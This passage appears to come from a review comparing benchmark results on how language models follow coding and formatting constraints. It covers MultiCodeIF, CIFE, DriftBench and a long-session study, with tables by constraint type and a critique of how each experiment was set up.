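Most published rates by constraint type are for first attempts. DriftBench also tested whether models could restate their constraints, but the other experiments below score only what the models wrote.

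### First attempts by category

MultiCodeIF has 1,526 tasks with one constraint each, spread over nine categories and 14 programming languages. The table gives the six-model averages from *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following*, followed by averages for the four large models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) and the two small ones (Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B).

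| Category | Example of a constraint | All six models (%) | Large models (%) | Small models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Use the pandas library | 73.6 | 76.9 | 67.9 |
| Code context | Use a method from the existing code | 71.3 | 78.3 | 60.9 |
| Exemplar | Follow the example code | 58.8 | 70.8 | 40.0 |
| Algorithm | Use dynamic programming | 54.7 | 64.4 | 42.7 |
| Scenario | Write for a programming contest | 52.3 | 64.0 | 30.0 |
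| Coding style | Use snake_case for variables | 51.8 | 57.9 | 44.0 |
| Data structure | Use a binary search tree | 49.3 | 53.2 | 43.3 |
| Interface specification | Return a list | 46.8 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Code quality | Make the code readable | 33.0 | 46.3 | 3.5 |

(The printed six-model averages don't quite match the paper's results for individual models. The largest difference is about 2.5 points.)

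Code quality constraints have the lowest average, 33.0%, mainly because the small models hardly ever satisfied them. This average is a poor guide to any particular model, since even the large models ranged from 27.0% for DeepSeek-R1 to 67.0% for Claude. Claude did better on code quality than on algorithms, coding style, data structures or interfaces.

Interfaces and data structures were hard for every model. All six scored between 39.9% and 55.2% in both categories, and the large models were only about 10 points ahead of the small ones. Some of these constraints, such as a required return type, are very explicit, which counts against the paper's conclusion that models handle explicit constraints well and struggle with abstract ones.

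GPT-4o fails half of the interface constraints, which is odd because some are as simple as returning a list. The verifier may explain part of this. Fixed rules check most interface and data-structure constraints, and a rule that handles one of the 14 languages incorrectly would lower every model's score. In the Tencent experiment, more than a third of the failures the scorer first recorded were false alarms. GPT-4-Turbo, rather than a set of fixed rules, judges code quality, so a difference between categories may come from the checking as much as from the models.

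Gunnu, Guttula and Patel (2025), in *CIFE*, tested 14 models on 1,000 Python tasks with an average of seven constraints each. The constraints fall into 13 categories: code structure, input and output, error handling, data processing, performance, library use, testing, documentation, security and privacy, reproducibility, mathematical computation, file management, and user interaction. Models consistently did worst on security and performance, and relatively well on error handling and input and output.

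In one example, a model was asked to write a web service where users can register and to store passwords only as hashes, which are scrambled versions that hide the original. Its program used the required web framework and protected its database queries against malicious input, but it saved the passwords as plain text.

The percentages depend heavily on the benchmark. GPT-4o satisfied 62.1% of the constraints in MultiCodeIF's single-constraint tasks and 92.4% of those in CIFE. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote many of CIFE's constraints and judged whether each was satisfied. Some of CIFE's constraints describe what the program should output, such as rounding the result to two decimal places, and so are not constraints in the sense used here. Finding the lowest-scoring categories within one benchmark is more informative than comparing percentages across benchmarks.

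CIFE also counts programs that both work and satisfy every constraint. GPT-4o-mini judged whether they worked by reading the code, without running tests. GPT-4o satisfied every constraint in 65.6% of tasks, but did so with a correct program in only 47.9%. For o3-mini, a reasoning model, the figures were 84.0% and 72.0%. Reasoning may help with constraints too, since one small IBM Granite model satisfied all of them in 39.3% of tasks with its reasoning mode off and 44.9% with it on.

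### More constraints in one request

MultiCodeIF also has tasks that add constraints one at a time, up to four. The published results cover only data-structure constraints, such as which structure to use, how many elements it may hold and which operations the program must perform on it.

| Constraints in the request | GPT-4o, per-constraint rate (%) | GPT-4o, all-constraints rate (%) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, per-constraint rate (%) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all-constraints rate (%) |
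|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.5 | 54.5 | 50.3 | 50.3 |
| 2 | 49.4 | 35.2 | 51.8 | 37.6 |
| 3 | 47.7 | 26.1 | 45.9 | 24.8 |
| 4 | 42.4 | 18.8 | 43.9 | 20.6 |

GPT-4o's all-constraints rate fell by about 36 points, but its per-constraint rate fell by only 12. Most of the larger fall comes from the stricter count, because each added constraint is another chance to miss one, and a single miss is enough to fail. The smaller fall could mean that each constraint gets harder to follow alongside others, or that the constraints added later were harder to begin with. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

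Model size made less difference with four constraints than with one. The five models in this test, which didn't include DeepSeek-R1, scored between 41.8% and 55.2% with one constraint and between 10.9% and 20.6% with four. CIFE shows a similar decline as constraints accumulate, though o3-mini's performance fell less than that of the other models. The results show that models struggle with longer lists, but neither benchmark tested a remedy on them, so it isn't clear whether one would help.

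### Constraints against default

*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* reports that, in the main Tencent experiment, models kept 99.8% of the ordinary constraints and 90.5% of the constraints that went against their defaults. (Its final failure counts give 99.9% and 90.7%.) The gap comes almost entirely from two constraints.

Each of the 12 tasks had two constraints against default, 24 in all. Two of the 24, both about styling web pages, accounted for 36 of the 46 violations. Models broke the requirement to use CSS Modules in 17 of 21 programs. They broke a ban on inline styles, which are formatting instructions written directly into a page's elements, in 19 of 21. Models broke the other 22 constraints only 10 times in about 450 checks, a compliance rate of nearly 98%.

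Some of those 22 may not have gone against the models' habits. The paper chose its counter-intuitive constraints by predicting what a model would normally write, but didn't run the tasks without the constraints to check the prediction.

A follow-up experiment tested Claude Opus on eight constraints that went against the model's defaults and had nothing to do with web styling, applying each to nine programs. They included bans on Python's logging module, on f-strings (a common way to insert values into text) and on pathlib. Opus kept seven of the constraints every time and broke the eighth, a ban on urllib, every time.

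The pathlib ban required Opus to use the older os.path functions, which is the reverse of the line-counting constraint. Opus may have obeyed the ban easily because it would have used os.path anyway, in which case the ban didn't test whether Opus could override a habit.

In all nine violations of the urllib ban, the program used `urllib.parse` to split up a web address. The paper suggests that a ban on a whole module may be easier to break than a ban on one function, because the module contains tools for several jobs. The experiment didn't include a ban that named `urllib.parse`, which would help to show whether Opus had misread the ban or was following a habit.

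### Constraints that contradict each other

The CSS Modules result has another problem, because the constraint clashed with the single-file rule in the same task. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* attributes five failures to this contradiction and another 17 to habit. Those 22 failures occurred in 21 programs, so at least one program appears in both counts.

The larger problem is that the contradiction affected all 21 programs, not just five, because they all had to satisfy the same six constraints. The final counts show no violations of the output-format constraint in any task, so the models put everything in a single file when the two constraints clashed. Four programs still passed the CSS Modules check. They may have imported a stylesheet they didn't supply, since the scorer looks for patterns such as import statements.

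The prompt may therefore have caused the 17 failures, rather than a persistent habit of the model. The ban on inline styles could have the same flaw, because the paper gives a CSS Modules import as the required alternative. If that task also demanded a single file, the two constraints behind most of the violations were both impossible to satisfy properly.

Developers can look for such contradictions before blaming the model, by trying to write one short program that satisfies the whole list.

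### Whether prohibitions are harder

*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y", because a ban requires the model to suppress something it has already started to do. The paper didn't test this, and its results are mixed. Models broke the requirement to use CSS Modules about as often as the ban on inline styles, and Opus never broke most of the bans in the follow-up.

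DriftBench found the opposite for research proposals. Kruthof had Claude Opus 4.6 sort the 234 hard constraints into eight types. Judging models then checked each constraint separately in proposals from the five commercial models. The table shows how often a proposal stretched or violated a constraint.

| Type of constraint | Number of constraints | Not fully met, all conditions (%) | Not fully met under pressure (%) |
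|---|---|---|---|
| Resource limit | 7 | 19.8 | 25.7 |
| Count or scope limit | 7 | 9.6 | 15.7 |
| Data source | 16 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Minimum sample | 35 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| Design requirement | 71 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Method requirement | 56 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Duration | 17 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Prohibition | 25 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

Models kept prohibitions best and resource limits worst. This is probably because a model can obey a prohibition by leaving something out, whereas everything it adds to a proposal uses up part of the budget. The requests that put pressure on the models asked for additions, which should make resource limits harder to keep. However, Kruthof found no statistically detectable difference in how much pressure affected each type of constraint, so this explanation remains a guess.

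The ranking is also uncertain. Only seven of the constraints are resource limits, and no person checked the labels that Opus assigned. The models didn't all have the same judge. Nearly all the misses were stretches, and a budget is easier to stretch than a ban. The comparison also leaves out each brief's "banned moves", which are prohibitions too but appear on a separate list.

Neither set of results shows that prohibitions are harder or easier to follow as a class. A model doesn't have to change anything to obey a ban on something it wasn't going to do, but it has to find another method if its usual one is banned. To separate these cases, researchers would need to count how often the model does the forbidden thing in runs without the ban, like the no-rule runs in ICLWorld.

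### Session length or habit

The strongest claim that prohibitions are harder to obey than requirements is about long conversations. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) argues that models gradually stop obeying prohibitions but continue to meet requirements.

The models had to investigate a fault in a web application. On the second turn, they read a policy with eight formatting rules (five bans and three requirements) and had to acknowledge them. Later, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checked the report against all eight rules. Gamage varied when this request came, from the fifth turn to the twenty-fifth, and ran each version about 30 times. Nobody asked the models to restate the rules later.

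Gamage tested 12 models and published per-rule results for four. One of the four, Gemma 4 31B, kept every rule in these runs. The table shows how often the other three kept each rule in their reports when the request came on turn 5 and on turn 25.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 (%) | Qwen 3.5 (%) | Nemotron 120B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73 / 20 | 60 / 10 | 77 / 63 |
| No code blocks | 100 / 53 | 100 / 93 | 100 / 100 |
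| No headings marked with # | 100 / 87 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| No first person | 100 / 97 | 100 / 93 | 100 / 97 |
| Never use the word "however" | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 97 |
| Begin with a status label | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 57 / 100 |
| Include the incident number | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 37 / 100 |
| End with an audit tag | 100 / 100 | 47 / 33 | 43 / 87 |

Most of the decline is in compliance with the ban on bullet points, which Mistral and Qwen largely stopped following. Mistral also began to break the ban on code blocks. Compliance with the other bans stayed high in the same conversations. Qwen left out the required audit tag more often than it broke any ban except the one on bullet points, while Nemotron met all three requirements more often in long sessions than in short ones. The results therefore don't support a general rule that models stop following bans over time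 but keep meeting requirements.

The strength of the model's habits fits the differences between bans better than session length, which can't explain them because it was the same for all five. A request for a detailed report tends to produce lists, so a model has to avoid bullet points again and again, whereas it may never have been inclined to write "however" in a technical report. But Gamage didn't run the task without the rules, so we don't know how often these models would have used either by default.

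Context length still affects compliance with the ban that models find hard, the one on bullet points. In another set of runs, Gamage added descriptions of 20 tools, about 10,000 tokens. When the request came on turn 5, Qwen's compliance with the bullet-point ban fell from 60% to 10%, as low as after 25 turns without the descriptions. Its compliance with the other four bans stayed at 100%. In Gamage's statistical analysis, the amount of text predicted failures but the number of turns did not. Most likely, habit determines which constraint a model breaks, and a longer context makes the model break it more often.

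The model's own earlier answers may add to the effect. Once a model has used bullet points, the conversation contains examples for it to copy, while every status label is a cue to write another. Gamage notes that the experiment can't rule this out.

Gamage tested formatting rules for reports, so the results are only indirect evidence about library bans in code. Gamage also claims in the abstract that repeating the rules before compliance drops too far restores it, but the experiment had no condition in which the rules were repeated.

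### What remains after a remedy

Researchers have rarely reported how a remedy's effect varies by constraint type. The clearest example of a constraint that kept being broken after rewording is the urllib ban, which Opus broke in all nine runs, three with each prompt format. Rewording also made no clear difference to compliance with the styling constraints. These results are only weak evidence that the violations are hard to fix, because all three formats gave the model the same information. Nobody appears to have shown Opus the `urllib.parse` violation and asked it to correct the code. The violation would probably be easy to fix, since the feedback could name the offending import.

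MultiCodeIF is a harder test of repair loops. After four rounds of repair, 16.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's programs and 21.4% of GPT-4o's were still marked as breaking their constraint. Some of these failures may be hard to repair, but others could be false alarms that no rewrite would remove.

In DriftBench, the monitoring model often had to repeat its warnings. Kruthof found that when it named a constraint as broken, it named the same one again after the next turn in 65.3% of cases, compared with 50.2% for constraints it hadn't just named. Models may really have kept breaking those constraints despite the warnings, or the monitor may have repeated its own mistakes. Kruthof doesn't treat the difference as an effect of the warnings.

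A better test would run a repair loop on many types of constraint, using one verifier to guide the repairs and another to score the results. It would also have to ask the model to restate the constraints before its first draft, so that researchers could tell violations that resist repair from misreadings. The available results leave half of the entries in the last column below unresolved.

| Constraint type | Kept before any remedy | Best remedy tested | What remains |
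|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary constraints (Tencent) | 99.9% | Different list formats, no clear effect | 1 violation in 988 checks |
| CSS Modules together with a single-file rule (Tencent) | 4 of 21 programs | Different list formats, no clear effect | 17 of 21 programs, and a contradiction that only a person can settle |
| Ban on inline styles (Tencent) | 2 of 21 programs | Different list formats, no clear effect | 19 of 21 programs |
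| Ban on urllib (Tencent) | 0 of 9 programs | Different list formats, no effect | 9 of 9 programs |
| Single constraints of all nine categories (MultiCodeIF) | 63.0% for Claude, 62.1% for GPT-4o | Four repair rounds | 16.6% of programs for Claude, 21.4% for GPT-4o |
| Four data-structure constraints at once (MultiCodeIF) | 20.6% for Claude, 18.8% for GPT-4o | None | Unknown |
| Security and performance (CIFE) | Lowest of 13 categories | None | Unknown |
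| Resource limits in research proposals (DriftBench) | 80.2%, averaged over all conditions | No results by type | Unknown |
| Prohibitions in research proposals (DriftBench) | 97.5%, averaged over all conditions | No results by type | Unknown |
| Ban on bullet points in long sessions (Mistral Large 3) | 73% on turn 5, 20% on turn 25 | None | Unknown |
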